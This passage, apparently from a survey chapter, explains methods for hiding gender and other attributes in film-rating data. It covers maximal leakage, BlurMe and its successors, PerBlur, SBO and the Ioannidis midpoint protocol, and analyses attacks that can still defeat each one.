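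The program of Salamatian and colleagues needed to change less than 15% because its guarantee is much weaker. It hides only party, and only if the estimated distribution is right. They also acknowledge that, unlike differential privacy, it cannot guarantee protection against an attacker with other information about the user. For example, a released profile could be independent of party nationally but still reveal it to someone who knows the user's state. Local differential privacy covers every attribute and every kind of background knowledge, so it has to obscure nearly everything in the history, including the tastes a recommender needs.

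### Maximal leakage

Newer measures aim for a guarantee between these two. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which a release can increase the chance of correctly guessing anything about the true data, whether party, religion or a fact the designer never considered. This factor is the sum, over all possible releases, of the highest probability that any true value gives to each release.

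If users flip a quarter of their answers about one show, the factor is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and the maximal leakage is log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits. No attribute can become more than 1.5 times as easy to guess from this answer. The chance of guessing party correctly rose from 50% to 65%, a factor of 1.3. The calculation requires knowing which true values are possible but not how common they are, so errors in estimating their distribution don't affect the result.

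Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and Issa and colleagues argue that mutual information can rank defences in the wrong order. They use an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. For a 64-bit password, one system reveals the entire password in one case out of eight and almost nothing otherwise, while another always reveals the first nine bits. Mutual information ranks the first system as safer, because it leaks about 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9, even though the first system's attacker obtains the password at least an eighth of the time and the second's still has to guess 55 bits. Maximal leakage correctly ranks the second system as safer.

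Maximal leakage adds up over long histories. For 50 entries flipped independently, it totals about 29 bits if every profile is possible, which places no limit on what an attacker can learn about a one-bit attribute such as party. Issa and colleagues also found that adding independent noise to each value generally does worse by this measure than rounding the data to a few representative values. That favours an approach like clustering. A release that can only be one of 25 profiles has a maximal leakage of at most log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. This still doesn't protect party, but it limits how well an attacker could use the profile to guess something rare, such as which of a million customers the user is.

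*Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that maximal leakage is also an average over the possible releases, so a rare but revealing one can go unnoticed. Pointwise maximal leakage instead gives each release its own value. The two rules that changed a quarter of the answers have the same maximal leakage about party, because both raise the attacker's chance by a factor of 1.3. But under the one-sided rule, the answer "not liked" raises it by 1.6, as much as a truthful answer would, so a designer who set a pointwise limit of 1.3 would reject that rule. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) uses the pointwise measure to design a defence from a sample, and also considers guarantees that may fail with a small, fixed probability.

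### Recent applications to film ratings

Recent work on recommenders mostly uses mutual information as something to minimize during training, and seldom as a guarantee. Yu and colleagues, whose method adjusts the finished user vectors, estimate the mutual information between vector and attribute with a helper classifier. They compare their results with those of a simpler defence that adds random noise to the vectors and that they label "DP", for differential privacy. These are the results for gender on MovieLens 1M, with attack scores in balanced accuracy:

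| Recommender | Attack, no defence | Attack, information minimized | Change in NDCG | Attack, noise added | Change in NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 76.1% | 47.5% | −3% | 55.3% | −76% |
| LightGCN | 71.3% | 51.2% | −2% | 66.3% | −67% |
| MultVAE | 72.1% | 53.2% | 0% | 68.5% | −16% |

Targeting one attribute clearly harms recommendations much less than adding noise to everything, which also blurs information about taste unrelated to gender. But the NCF vectors probably still reveal something about gender, even though the attacker was right only 47.5% of the time. That figure varied by less than one point between runs, so an attacker who reversed every guess would probably be right 52.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues also note that their estimate is guaranteed to be an upper limit on the true leak only if the helper classifier is accurate enough. If the classifier misses a pattern,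 the estimated leak can be close to zero even when the true leak is not. New probes exposed the same problem in adversarial training.

*Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) splits each user's vector in two. Training maximizes the information about the sensitive attribute in the first part and minimizes the information the two parts share. It also maximizes what the second part reveals about the user's viewing beyond what the first part does. The recommender can then use the second part.

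Adding noise without checking what an attacker can still infer is risky. *Privacy-Preserving Orthogonal Aggregation for Guaranteeing Gender Fairness in Federated Recommendation* (2024) tested F2MF, an earlier federated recommender in which users' devices add noise to the updates they send to the server. On MovieLens 1M, the server could still accurately infer the gender of many of the 6,022 users, even with more noise than F2MF's rules called for.

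*Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy to Improve the Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Recommendations* (2026) reports the formal privacy guarantee separately from the success of an actual attack. It applies differential privacy to varying shares of the MovieLens data, from none to all, with ε between 0.1 and 3, and measures how well an attacker can infer gender in each case. A smaller ε made the attack less successful. The measured risk still depends on the attack used. ε limits what any attacker can learn from the protected data, but it does not translate directly into how accurately an attacker can infer gender.

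## Hiding gender by adding and removing ratings

The random changes derived from information theory are hard to work out for thousands of films. A simpler defence is to edit each history by a fixed rule, adding ratings of films that are typical of the other gender. Weinsberg and colleagues proposed this method, called BlurMe, in 2012, together with their attack for inferring gender.

### How BlurMe edits a history

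BlurMe trains a logistic regression model on users whose gender is known. It then makes one list of films whose weights indicate a female user and another of films whose weights indicate a male user, each sorted from strongest weight to weakest. It adds ratings to a man's history for films on the female list that he has not rated, and to a woman's history for films on the male list that she has not rated. The number of added ratings is 1%, 5% or 10% of the number the user already has.

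There are three ways to pick the films. The random strategy gives every film on the list an equal chance, the sampled strategy is more likely to pick films with larger weights, and the greedy strategy starts at the top of the list and works down. Each added rating is either the film's average or the rating a recommender predicts for that user. Weinsberg and colleagues found almost no difference between the two, so Strucks and colleagues used the average, rounded to a whole star, when they rebuilt the method in 2019.

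Take a man with 100 ratings, to whom the attacker's logistic regression gives a total of −2, or a 12% probability of "female". At the 5% setting he gets five extra films. If each has an average of four stars, the result might look like this (the weights are invented):

| Strategy | Average weight | Added to the total | New total | Probability of "female" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 5 × 4 × 0.03 = 0.6 | −1.4 | 20% |
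| Sampled | 0.08 | 5 × 4 × 0.08 = 1.6 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Greedy | 0.20 | 5 × 4 × 0.20 = 4.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

His 100 real ratings are all still there, but five films with large weights are enough to outvote them.

To test BlurMe on MovieLens, Weinsberg and colleagues trained the attacker on unaltered histories and applied it to altered ones. Strucks and colleagues did the same. These are the attacker's accuracies:

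| Ratings added | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, random | 80.2% | 77.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Original, sampled | 80.2% | 75.2% | 58.6% | 35.5% |
| Original, greedy | 80.2% | 57.7% | 17.3% | 2.5% |
| Reproduction, greedy | 76% | 54% | 15% | 2% |
| Reproduction, greedy, rescaled stars | 81% | 78% | 74% | 70% |

In the last row, the attacker divides all stars by five before training, which shows how much the result depends on the attacker's settings. Strucks and colleagues do not explain the difference. If rescaling works like a heavier penalty on large weights, as suggested earlier, the classifier has to spread its weight over more films, so a few added ratings change the total less. The attacker's 70% accuracy is slightly below the 71.7% from always answering "male", so it has lost its advantage in accuracy. It may still rank men and women fairly well, but there is no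 AUC to check this.

Rescaling does not always restore an attacker's ability to infer gender. Slokom and colleagues also rescaled the ratings, but they chose the penalty by a systematic search. In their test of a slightly modified BlurMe, adding 10% extra ratings lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.22.

### Flipping the attacker's answers

An accuracy of 2.5% means that the classifier gets nearly every user's gender wrong. An attacker who knows that the users have applied BlurMe can swap the predicted labels and be right 97.5% of the time. The same classifier was right only 80.2% of the time on the original histories, so the defence has made gender easier to infer. BlurMe chooses which films to add based on each user's true gender, so the added films reveal it. By Fano's inequality, the altered histories must carry at least 0.69 bits of information about gender, which has an entropy of 0.86 bits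 on MovieLens.

Strucks and colleagues argue that a defence succeeds only when the attacker does no better than a coin toss. For groups of unequal size, an AUC of 0.5 is a better target. Greedy BlurMe at 1% reduced the attacker's accuracy to 57.7%, close to a coin toss, but the AUC in the test by Slokom and colleagues was still 0.76. An attacker could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by moving the cut-off.

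Strucks nonetheless argues in his thesis for pushing the accuracy of gender inference toward zero, because a company that bought the inferred genders would get mostly wrong ones, which are worse than useless. This works only if nobody checks the predictions. An attacker who knew the true gender of 20 users from another source would find nearly all 20 predictions wrong, and would almost certainly realize that the ratings had been altered.

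### Do the recommendations suffer?

Weinsberg and colleagues describe the effect on recommendations as insignificant. In the reproduction, the RMSE of matrix factorization improved from 0.877 on the original data to 0.869, 0.855 and 0.839 with 1%, 5% and 10% extra ratings. Weinsberg and colleagues had also seen an improvement and attributed it to the denser data. Strucks and colleagues suggest that the extra ratings help most for users who have few.

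The RMSE may also have fallen because some of the added ratings ended up among those used for testing. Each added rating is the film's rounded average, which is very easy to predict, so testing on them would lower the RMSE even if predictions of real ratings did not improve. At the 10% setting, about one rating in eleven is an addition. If the program predicted these to within about 0.2 stars, that would account for the whole improvement. Strucks and colleagues do not mention keeping the additions out of the test set. Slokom and colleagues warn about this problem and avoid it by setting aside 20% of each user's real ratings before altering the rest.

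### Spikes in the number of ratings

The greedy strategy adds ratings for the same few films to the profiles of everyone of the same gender. If all 4,331 men on MovieLens apply it, nearly all of them gain a rating for the film at the top of the women's list. Strucks and colleagues plotted the number of ratings per film and found that *Persuasion* had about ten times as many after BlurMe as before. An attacker can infer from such spikes that someone has edited the data, and which films to suspect.

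An attacker would not have the original counts, but could look for films that are obscure on a site such as IMDb and oddly popular in the dataset. Strucks is confident that this would work but did not test it. The attacker could then delete the suspicious films and classify users by the films that remain. His experiments suggest that this would be effective, since removing the most clearly gendered films barely hurt his gender classifier.

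Weinsberg and colleagues meant BlurMe to protect individual users. Slokom and colleagues note that the 2012 tests altered only 10% of the data at a time, which would not have produced obvious spikes. The spikes become a problem when a service applies BlurMe to all its users, or when the method becomes popular.

Strucks and colleagues designed BlurM(or)e to avoid the spikes. It uses the same lists and the greedy strategy, but drops a film from its list once the film has twice its original number of ratings. It then randomly deletes as many ratings as it added, all from users with at least 200. The total number of ratings stays close to a million, although seven of the 3,706 films lose all their ratings at the 10% setting. The RMSE again improved, to 0.847, but the same uncertainty about the test set applies.

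BlurM(or)e fares little better when the attacker flips the answers:

| Ratings added | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's accuracy | 76% | 64% | 36% | 19% |
| Accuracy after swapping the labels | 24% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

With 10% extra ratings, swapping the predicted labels gives 81% accuracy, higher than the 76% on unaltered data. With 5%, swapping them gives 64%, less than always answering "male", so adding a moderate number of ratings is safer than adding a large one. Strucks estimates that about 2% extra ratings would bring the accuracy to 50%.

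### Recognizing an edited history

Individual altered histories can still be distinguished from real ones after the spikes are hidden. Strucks trained a classifier to tell 3,020 unaltered MovieLens histories from 3,020 altered histories of different users. With 10% extra ratings, logistic regression classified 99.5% of histories correctly for BlurMe and 97.7% for BlurM(or)e.

The detector scored a baseline of 68% at telling the two halves of MovieLens apart when neither had been altered. This may be above 50% because the two groups joined the site at different times. Two of the films that pointed most strongly to the unaltered half, *Almost Famous* and *Meet the Parents*, came out in the autumn of 2000, when these users were still joining. The films that pointed to the half BlurMe had altered included *Steel Magnolias* and *Grand Hotel*, which are at the top of the two gender lists. The detector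 therefore also reveals which films BlurMe added.

Strucks then tried to disguise the altered histories a second time, adding films typical of real histories and removing films typical of altered ones. The existing detector's accuracy fell to about 51%, little better than guessing. But when he trained a new detector on the doubly disguised histories, it was right 96% to 99% of the time, and retraining would presumably have defeated a third disguise too.

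Strucks prefers BlurMeBetter, which changes fewer users' ratings. It skips a user if the gender classifier misidentifies that user's gender or is not confident enough. At the strictest threshold he tried, 99% confidence, it skipped 2,756 of the 6,040 users. With 10% extra ratings, the detector's accuracy fell to 79% and the gender classifier's to 19%. The detector was still 11 points above the baseline, which Strucks considers too little for an attacker to be sure of anything.

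An attacker could still exploit the 19% result by swapping the predicted genders. BlurMeBetter makes this worse because it doesn't alter the histories of users the classifier already got wrong, so swapping the labels will tend to give the right gender for both these users and the altered ones.

BlurMeBetter worked better on a sample of 400 Flixster users. With 5% extra ratings, the AUC for gender fell from 0.67 to 0.47, and the detector did no better than on real data. That is close to what a defence should achieve, but the AUC varied by about 0.11 between folds.

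### PerBlur and additions that suit the user

A man who adds a rating of *Gone with the Wind* to hide his gender may not want that film in his history, and the rating gives a recommender no accurate information about him. PerBlur, a method by Slokom and colleagues, selects films that are typical of the other gender and that the user might have watched.

PerBlur starts with the 50 films at the top of the other gender's list. It counts how many people with tastes similar to the user's have rated each one, and adds the films with the highest counts first. It gives each added film the rating that these neighbours' ratings predict for the user. The doubling cap from BlurM(or)e prevents spikes. When Slokom and colleagues let PerBlur choose from the whole catalogue instead of the top 50, the classifier inferred gender as accurately as it did from the original data. Choosing films that suit the user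 therefore conflicts with hiding gender, and the cut-off sets the balance between the two.

An optional step removes as many ratings as PerBlur added, starting with the films most typical of the user's gender. The table shows the AUC of logistic regression on MovieLens. Before any changes, the AUC was 0.87. As before, the attacker trained on unaltered histories and BlurMe had the doubling cap.

| Ratings added | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
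|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlurMe | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| BlurMe with removal | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| PerBlur | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PerBlur with removal | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Slokom and colleagues aim for an AUC of 0.5, not zero, because an attacker could flip predictions that are consistently wrong. PerBlur reaches this target by adding 5% to 10% extra ratings, or 2% if it also removes some. Removal is powerful because it takes away evidence for the user's true gender, while adding ratings supplies evidence against it. Removing ratings at random made almost no difference.

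They then trained a recommender on the altered data with 5% extra ratings and no removal, and measured how well it ranked the real ratings they had set aside. These are the NDCG scores on MovieLens:

| | All users | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0.1634 | 0.1478 | 0.1695 | 0.0217 |
| BlurMe | 0.1536 | 0.1338 | 0.1614 | 0.0276 |
| PerBlur | 0.1637 | 0.1435 | 0.1716 | 0.0281 |

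BlurMe reduced recommendation quality by 6%, while PerBlur did not reduce it on average, which supports choosing additions to suit the user. On Flixster, PerBlur needed 10% extra ratings and reduced quality by about 3.6%, compared with 6.4% for BlurMe. PerBlur with removal was more effective against the classifier, but it reduced quality by 6% on MovieLens even at the 2% setting.

The methods affected women and men differently, which the averages don't show. Women already received worse recommendations than men on MovieLens, and both methods widened the gap, although women were still better off with PerBlur than with BlurMe. Slokom and colleagues conclude that PerBlur is somewhat better at preserving fairness. Their measure compares how much each group's score changed, which can be misleading. PerBlur scores better on this measure on Flixster, where men also had the better recommendations,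 but BlurMe narrowed the gap there from 0.0064 to 0.0017 by harming men's recommendations more than women's. Whether that counts as fair depends on whether fairness means equal results or equal losses.

The researchers measured diversity by how often the recommender correctly suggested films highly typical of the user's own gender. Among the ten most typical films, the rate fell from 0.0020 to 0.0003 for women and from 0.0045 to 0.0005 for men when PerBlur also removed ratings. When it only added ratings, the rate barely changed. But a suggestion counts as correct only if the user had rated the film, so some of this gain in diversity is the loss in accuracy described in another way. The researchers also assume that people will appreciate less stereotyped suggestions, without asking users which lists they preferred.

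Slokom and colleagues defend the lack of a formal guarantee. They argue that people protect their privacy offline by deciding what to tell whom, and that a user can easily see why *Gone with the Wind* would disguise a man. They also think that an attacker may give up if inferring gender takes a lot of work and yields poor data. This is reasonable if the attacker applies a ready-made classifier, as they assume, but less convincing if the attacker is a company that knows which defence its users have.

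### Attackers who train on edited histories

In all the gender tests so far, the attacker learned from unaltered histories. The code for BlurM(or)e and PerBlur is public, so a better-informed attacker could run the defence on labelled users' histories and train on the result. If a service edits everyone's history, the attacker would not need to run the defence, because the labelled users' histories would already contain the changes.

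The invented example from naive Bayes shows what such an attacker would learn. In that example, 20% of the 300 women and 5% of the 700 men had rated *The Color Purple*, while 10% of the women and 20% of the men had rated *Dumb and Dumber*. Suppose these films top the two lists, so the greedy strategy adds *The Color Purple* to every man's ratings and *Dumb and Dumber* to every woman's, unless the cap stops it.

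| Women's share ÷ men's share | Before | After, no cap | After, with the doubling cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Color Purple* | 4 | 20% ÷ 100% = 0.2 | 20% ÷ 18.6% = 1.1 |
| *Dumb and Dumber* | 0.5 | 100% ÷ 20% = 5 | 66.7% ÷ 20% = 3.3 |

Without the cap, having rated *The Color Purple* becomes strong evidence that a user is a man, and not having rated it proves that the user is a woman. A retrained classifier would learn this without anyone flipping its answers. The cap happens to remove nearly all the evidence from *The Color Purple*, but it allows far too many added ratings of *Dumb and Dumber*, because doubling the ratings of a film that is popular with the larger group means adding many from the smaller one. If the film had been added for only 30 women, the same share of women as men would have rated it. A rule based on each group's share would therefore hide gender better from a retrained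 classifier than one based on a film's total.

PerBlur's AUC of 0.5 has a related weakness. The real ratings still point to the user's gender, while the added ones point the other way. At the right setting, the two cancel out for that particular classifier. If PerBlur only adds films, an attacker who ignores the 50 films on each list sees the rest of the history unchanged. Slokom and colleagues showed that PerBlur worked about as well against a support vector machine as against logistic regression, but the support vector machine had also been trained on unaltered data.

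Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues (2024), in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*, use a stronger test. Their attacker is a neural network that appears to train on the edited histories and then predicts the gender of other users. Their defence, SBO, scores each film by how stereotypical it is for a gender:

score for women = (share of women who rated it − share of men who rated it) ÷ the larger of the two shares.

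*The Color Purple* scores (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ 0.20 = 0.75 for women and −0.75 for men. A user's own score is the average (or median) over the films in their history, and SBO only edits the histories of users who score at or above the mean for all users. It selects films numbering at most 10% of each history. It can add films stereotypical of the other gender, remove films stereotypical of the user's own, or do half of each. It then makes each planned change with a probability equal to the absolute value of the film's score, so *The Color Purple*, if selected, would have a 75% chance of being added or removed.

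This randomness makes the edits harder to learn than BlurMe's, because two men with identical histories can receive different edits. A drawback of the score is that it is most extreme for rarely rated films, where a few people decide the shares. A MovieLens film with ratings from ten women and one man scores 0.96 for women, well above *The Color Purple* in the example. SBO also doesn't cap how many users can receive the same film, so spikes could return.

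Escobedo and colleagues tested SBO with three recommenders on MovieLens and on music data from Last.fm, and compared it with PerBlur and other methods. They report that SBO reduced the leak of gender information while keeping recommendations about as accurate, and that it balanced privacy and accuracy better than comparable methods. They measured only the attacker's success and the accuracy of the recommendations, so SBO's effects on fairness and diversity remain open questions. Because the attacker could learn from edited histories, the reduction is better evidence of protection than the much larger drops reported for BlurMe.

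## A protocol that subtracts the attribute from the ratings

BlurMe and its successors hide gender by adding or removing titles, but none comes with a proof that it works. In 2014, Ioannidis and colleagues proposed a defence that also changes the star ratings, and proved that it hides the attribute completely if ratings follow the linear model behind matrix factorization. The defence needs the service's help, because users can't know how differently women and men rate each film.

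### The midpoint protocol

The service estimates each title's attribute bias from labelled users and publishes it. A program on the user's side then calculates

reported rating = true rating − x × b,

where b is the title's bias and x is +1 for women and −1 for men. Suppose men give a film 4.0 stars on average and women give it 3.4. The bias is half the difference, or −0.3. A man therefore subtracts 0.3 from his rating and a woman adds 0.3 to hers, so both groups' reported ratings average 3.7, the midpoint. Differences in personal taste remain. A man who gave the film five stars reports 4.7, and a man who gave it two reports 1.7.

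The service then looks for the user vector that best explains the reported ratings, by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. If each vector is a single number, the solution is

user's number = sum of (reported rating × title's number) ÷ sum of (title's number)².

For example, if a user reports four stars for a film whose number is 2 and two stars for a film whose number is 1, the user gets (8 + 2) ÷ (4 + 1) = 2. The predicted rating for a third film with the number 1.5 is then three stars.

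This prediction leaves out the attribute bias, because the service does not have x. For a film with a bias of −0.3, the prediction will be 0.3 stars too low for the average man and 0.3 too high for the average woman. The user's program could correct this privately by adding x × b back, if the service has published the biases of the films it recommends.

A simpler protocol could give the same privacy and accuracy: the service would publish all its title vectors, and the user's program would calculate the user vector and send only that. But a competitor could then use the published vectors to offer the same service. Ioannidis and colleagues therefore judge a protocol by how much the service has to disclose, as well as by how much privacy and accuracy are lost.

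### Privacy, accuracy and disclosure

They prove that the midpoint protocol hides the attribute, that no other protocol that hides it is more accurate, and that any protocol that hides it while disclosing less about the titles is less accurate. They measure accuracy by the expected squared distance between the estimated and true user vectors, for the user with the largest error.

The protocol's privacy follows from the linear model, in which a rating is user vector · title vector + x × b + noise. Subtracting x × b leaves an expression without x, so a man and a woman with the same vector report ratings with the same distribution, and no classifier can tell them apart. Privacy is perfect if the vectors are also independent of gender.

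To prove the second part, suppose that a rival protocol also hid gender but estimated the vector more accurately. The service could imitate it using only the midpoint ratings. It would add b to each of them, which gives the ratings of a woman with this user's vector, and then run the rival protocol as if the user were a woman. If the user is actually a man, the result has the same distribution, because the rival protocol hides gender. The service would thus get the rival's accuracy from the midpoint ratings. But the midpoint protocol already uses the estimator with the smallest worst-case error for those ratings, so there can be no such rival. (With Gaussian noise, this estimator is the least-squares method above.)

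A service that knew the user's gender could not estimate the vector any better, because it would start by subtracting the same bias. It could make better predictions only by adding the bias back at the end.

For the third part, suppose that a protocol gives users the same information about two films whose biases are 0.3 and 0.1. The user's program cannot tell which bias applies, so its output must hide gender in both cases. A woman's rating must therefore look the same as a man's rating 0.6 stars lower, in case the bias is 0.3, and the same as a man's rating 0.2 stars lower, in case it is 0.1. So two women's ratings 0.4 stars apart must also look the same, as must ratings 0.8 stars apart, 1.2 stars apart, and so on. The service cannot distinguish between users with very different tastes, and since the model sets no limit on the size of a rating, the worst-case error is infinite.

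Real ratings stop at five stars, so withholding the exact biases would do less damage in practice. Ioannidis and colleagues leave open whether a service could publish rounded biases if it accepted slightly imperfect privacy.

Under this theorem, the service can no longer uncover gender by choosing which titles to ask about, because the reported ratings do not depend on x for any choice of titles, even if it picks later titles based on earlier answers. The service can still choose titles that reveal the most about the user's taste. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but a fast method can achieve at least 63% of the largest possible improvement over a given starting set.

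### Films that one group rates more often

The theorem assumes that users rate every title the service asks about. This is plausible for short videos, but people cannot rate a film they have not seen. If 60% of men and 20% of women have rated a film, whether a user has rated it is still evidence of their gender after the protocol subtracts the bias from the ratings.

Ioannidis and colleagues solve this problem by sub-sampling. For each title, the service also publishes the ratio of the two groups' shares. Users in the group that rates the title more often then report it only some of the time:

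chance of reporting = smaller share ÷ larger share.

For this film, the chance is 20% ÷ 60%, so a man who has rated it reports it a third of the time. Women who have rated it always report it, so 20% of men (a third of 60%) and 20% of women report the film. If a man does not report the film, the service cannot tell whether he has rated it.

At most 20% of men can report the film, because only 20% of women have a rating to report and the protocol, unlike BlurMe, does not let users invent ratings. If more men reported it, its presence would again suggest that the user is a man.

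A second theorem extends the results on accuracy and disclosure to the protocol with sub-sampling, but under stricter assumptions. It assumes that users rate titles independently of one another and that the noise is Gaussian. It also compares the protocol only with others that choose separately from the titles more common among men and those more common among women.

The user's program must keep a record of which ratings it has withheld. If it chose again at random for each request, a man who had rated the film would have an 87% chance of reporting it at least once in five requests. About 52% of men would then have reported it, compared with 20% of women. Ioannidis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the service asks about different titles each time.

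### Results on films and television

Ioannidis and colleagues tested the protocol on MovieLens, the Flixster sample and their 365 Politics-and-TV respondents, using ten-fold cross-validation. For each test user, they applied the defence to a random 70% of the ratings, then used the altered ratings to infer the attribute and to predict the remaining 30%.

They tried four classifiers: multinomial naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and the factor-based method. (The support vector machine was too slow for Flixster.)

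On the film data, subtraction and sub-sampling together reduced the AUC of every classifier to between 0.50 and 0.55, for both gender and age. For gender on MovieLens, the AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.82 to 0.54. The two steps also raised the RMSE by up to 5%. In the television survey, where nearly everyone had rated nearly every show, subtraction alone brought the AUC to around 0.5 for both gender and party, and raised the RMSE by 2%.

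These costs are larger than they sound, because even removing all information about personal taste from the rating values raised the RMSE by only about 15% on films and 9% on television. One comparison method did this by replacing each of a user's ratings with the title's average. By this measure, the protocol gave up as much as a third of the benefit of personal ratings on films and about a fifth on television.

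Part of this loss was probably avoidable. To predict the remaining ratings, Ioannidis and colleagues used the factor-based method's guess of the user's gender, which was little better than a coin toss after the defence. For a film with a bias of 0.3, a wrong guess moves the prediction 0.6 stars from where a correct guess would put it. Leaving the bias out would add an error of 0.3 stars to every prediction, but it would halve the average squared error from this source.

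With sub-sampling, four fifths of the respondents to the television survey reported all their ratings, and the rest withheld at most 5%. The median user appears to have withheld about 10% of their ratings on Flixster and 23% on MovieLens, and nobody withheld more than half.

### Where the information is

Ioannidis and colleagues also tested each half of the defence separately on the film data. Subtraction alone stopped only the factor-based method. Sub-sampling alone stopped the other classifiers, but the factor-based method still had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.71.

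This is because the other three classifiers enter an unrated film as zero, so the average entry depends on both how many people rate the film and how many stars they give it. If 60% of men rate the film in the two examples and give it an average of 4.0 stars, the average entry for all men is 0.6 × 4.0 = 2.40. The factor-based method uses only the ratings that exist.

| | Average entry, men | Average entry, women | Average rating, men | Average rating, women |
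|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.40 | 0.68 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Subtraction alone | 2.22 | 0.74 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Sub-sampling alone | 0.80 | 0.68 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.74 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Subtraction barely narrows the gap between the average entries. Sub-sampling nearly closes that gap but leaves the gap between the average ratings unchanged. The two experiments therefore confirm that the choice of titles and the star ratings each reveal the attribute. They are also consistent with Strucks's finding that logistic regression does as well without the star ratings.

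In a later experiment, Escobedo and colleagues found further evidence that the choice of titles matters. Their defence hid gender best when it removed stereotypical titles from users' histories. Adding titles made the defence less effective in most of the configurations they tried, and they suspect this was because the pool of titles to add was limited.

With sub-sampling alone, three classifiers failed to infer the attribute, but a fourth still reached an AUC of about 0.7. So the failure of all four against the full protocol does not prove that the protocol removes all information about the attribute.

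The test is weaker still because all the classifiers had learned from unaltered ratings, as in the tests of BlurMe. If the theorem's assumptions held, retraining the classifiers on defended ratings would not help. Retraining would therefore have been the most direct test of those assumptions, but Ioannidis and colleagues do not report doing it.

The AUC of 0.54 on MovieLens suggests that the assumptions do not hold exactly. If the ratings held no remaining information about the attribute, chance would typically move the AUC only about 0.01 from 0.5 with that many users. The remaining leak is therefore small but probably real. The television sample is too small to detect a leak of that size.

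### Whole stars and equal averages

The linear model assumes that a rating can be any number, but people give whole stars. After subtraction, a man's rating of the example film therefore always ends in .7 and a woman's in .3. The service knows the bias, so it can determine the user's gender with certainty from a single reported rating. The classifiers were trained without fractional ratings and did not exploit this pattern.

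Ioannidis and colleagues also tested a version that randomly rounds each reported rating up or down to a whole number, with probabilities that preserve its average value. A 3.7 becomes a 4 with 70% probability and a 3 with 30% probability. (The paper mistakenly swaps these probabilities.) Values above 5 become 5, and values below 1 become 1. Rounding barely changed the AUC or RMSE, so a real service should use it.

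Rounding removes the telltale decimals, but the two groups' ratings can still differ. Suppose every man who rates the film gives it four stars, while 40% of the women give it four and 60% give it three. These are the ratings they report after subtraction and rounding:

| Reported stars | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 70% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Women | 42% | 46% | 12% | 3.7 |

The averages are equal, but only women report five stars. An attacker who knows this can identify some of the women with certainty.

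Equal averages offer some protection even if the linear model is wrong. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from the vectors inside language models, proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. Here "better" means a lower average penalty of the kind used in training, such as log-loss. The intuition is that a linear classifier's average score depends only on the average of its inputs, so equal averages give every group the same average score. In the film example, the entries in the user-item matrix have equal averages after both steps of the protocol.

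That proof does not cover nonlinear classifiers. *LEACE* conjectures that only a defender who knows in detail how the data arose can stop nonlinear attackers in general without damaging the rest of the data. The midpoint theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the linear model describes exactly how ratings arise.

Using each person's true gender to correct their ratings could even help a nonlinear attacker. The research group EleutherAI gives this warning about a version of LEACE that, like the midpoint protocol, needs the true group of everyone whose data it changes. Unrounded ratings are an extreme case, because the correction adds decimals that were not there before.

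The guarantee also applies only to the data the service used to calculate the averages. For a film with ten ratings from women and ten from men, the estimated bias could easily be off by 0.2 stars, which would leave the two groups' reported ratings 0.4 stars apart on average.

### Films that go together

Sub-sampling equalizes how often men and women report each title, but not how often they report combinations of titles. Suppose that 60% of men and 20% of women have rated both parts of a two-part film, and nobody has rated only one part. Each man who rated them decides separately whether to report each part, with a one-third chance of reporting it.

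| | Both parts | Exactly one part | Neither part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6.7% | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Women | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Each part appears in 20% of men's histories and 20% of women's. But anyone who reports exactly one part must be a man, and someone who reports both is three times as likely to be a woman as a man. The defence creates this pattern by splitting up pairs of films in men's histories.

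Real films are less closely linked than those in this example, but users do not choose them independently. Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledge this, and take the low AUCs as evidence that the protocol works anyway. But those AUCs come from classifiers trained on unaltered histories, which do not contain the pattern that identifies a man in the example. A nonlinear classifier retrained on the protocol's output might find many such patterns.

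### Trusting the service

The theorem also assumes that the service is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol and publishes the true biases and ratios but may try to infer the attribute from what it receives. A dishonest service could publish a bias of 2 for a film that women and men rate equally. Women would then report two stars too few and men two stars too many, and the gap would reveal their gender.

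A user's program could reject such an extreme value. False biases of 0.2 on each of 100 films would be harder to notice, and together they could reveal almost as much. Since every user needs the same biases, the service can publish them, and outsiders with their own labelled ratings could check them.

### Attributes that nobody declared

The protocol hides only the attributes for which the service has published biases. Ioannidis and colleagues extend the subtraction to attributes with more than two values. For the seven MovieLens age brackets, the service would publish seven biases per film, and each user would apply the correction for their own bracket.

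Sub-sampling discards more ratings as the number of groups grows, because no group can report a film more often than the group that rates it least. If 60% of one age bracket and 5% of another have rated a film, the first can report only one in twelve of its ratings for that film. Hiding gender and age together would mean equalizing 14 groups.

Subtracting only the gender bias may not hide a user's gender from an attacker who knows their age. Suppose young men and older women give a film 4.0 stars, while young women and older men give it 3.4. If the four groups are equal in size, men and women both average 3.7, so the published gender bias is zero and nobody changes their rating. An attacker who knows that a user is young can still treat a high rating as evidence that the user is male.

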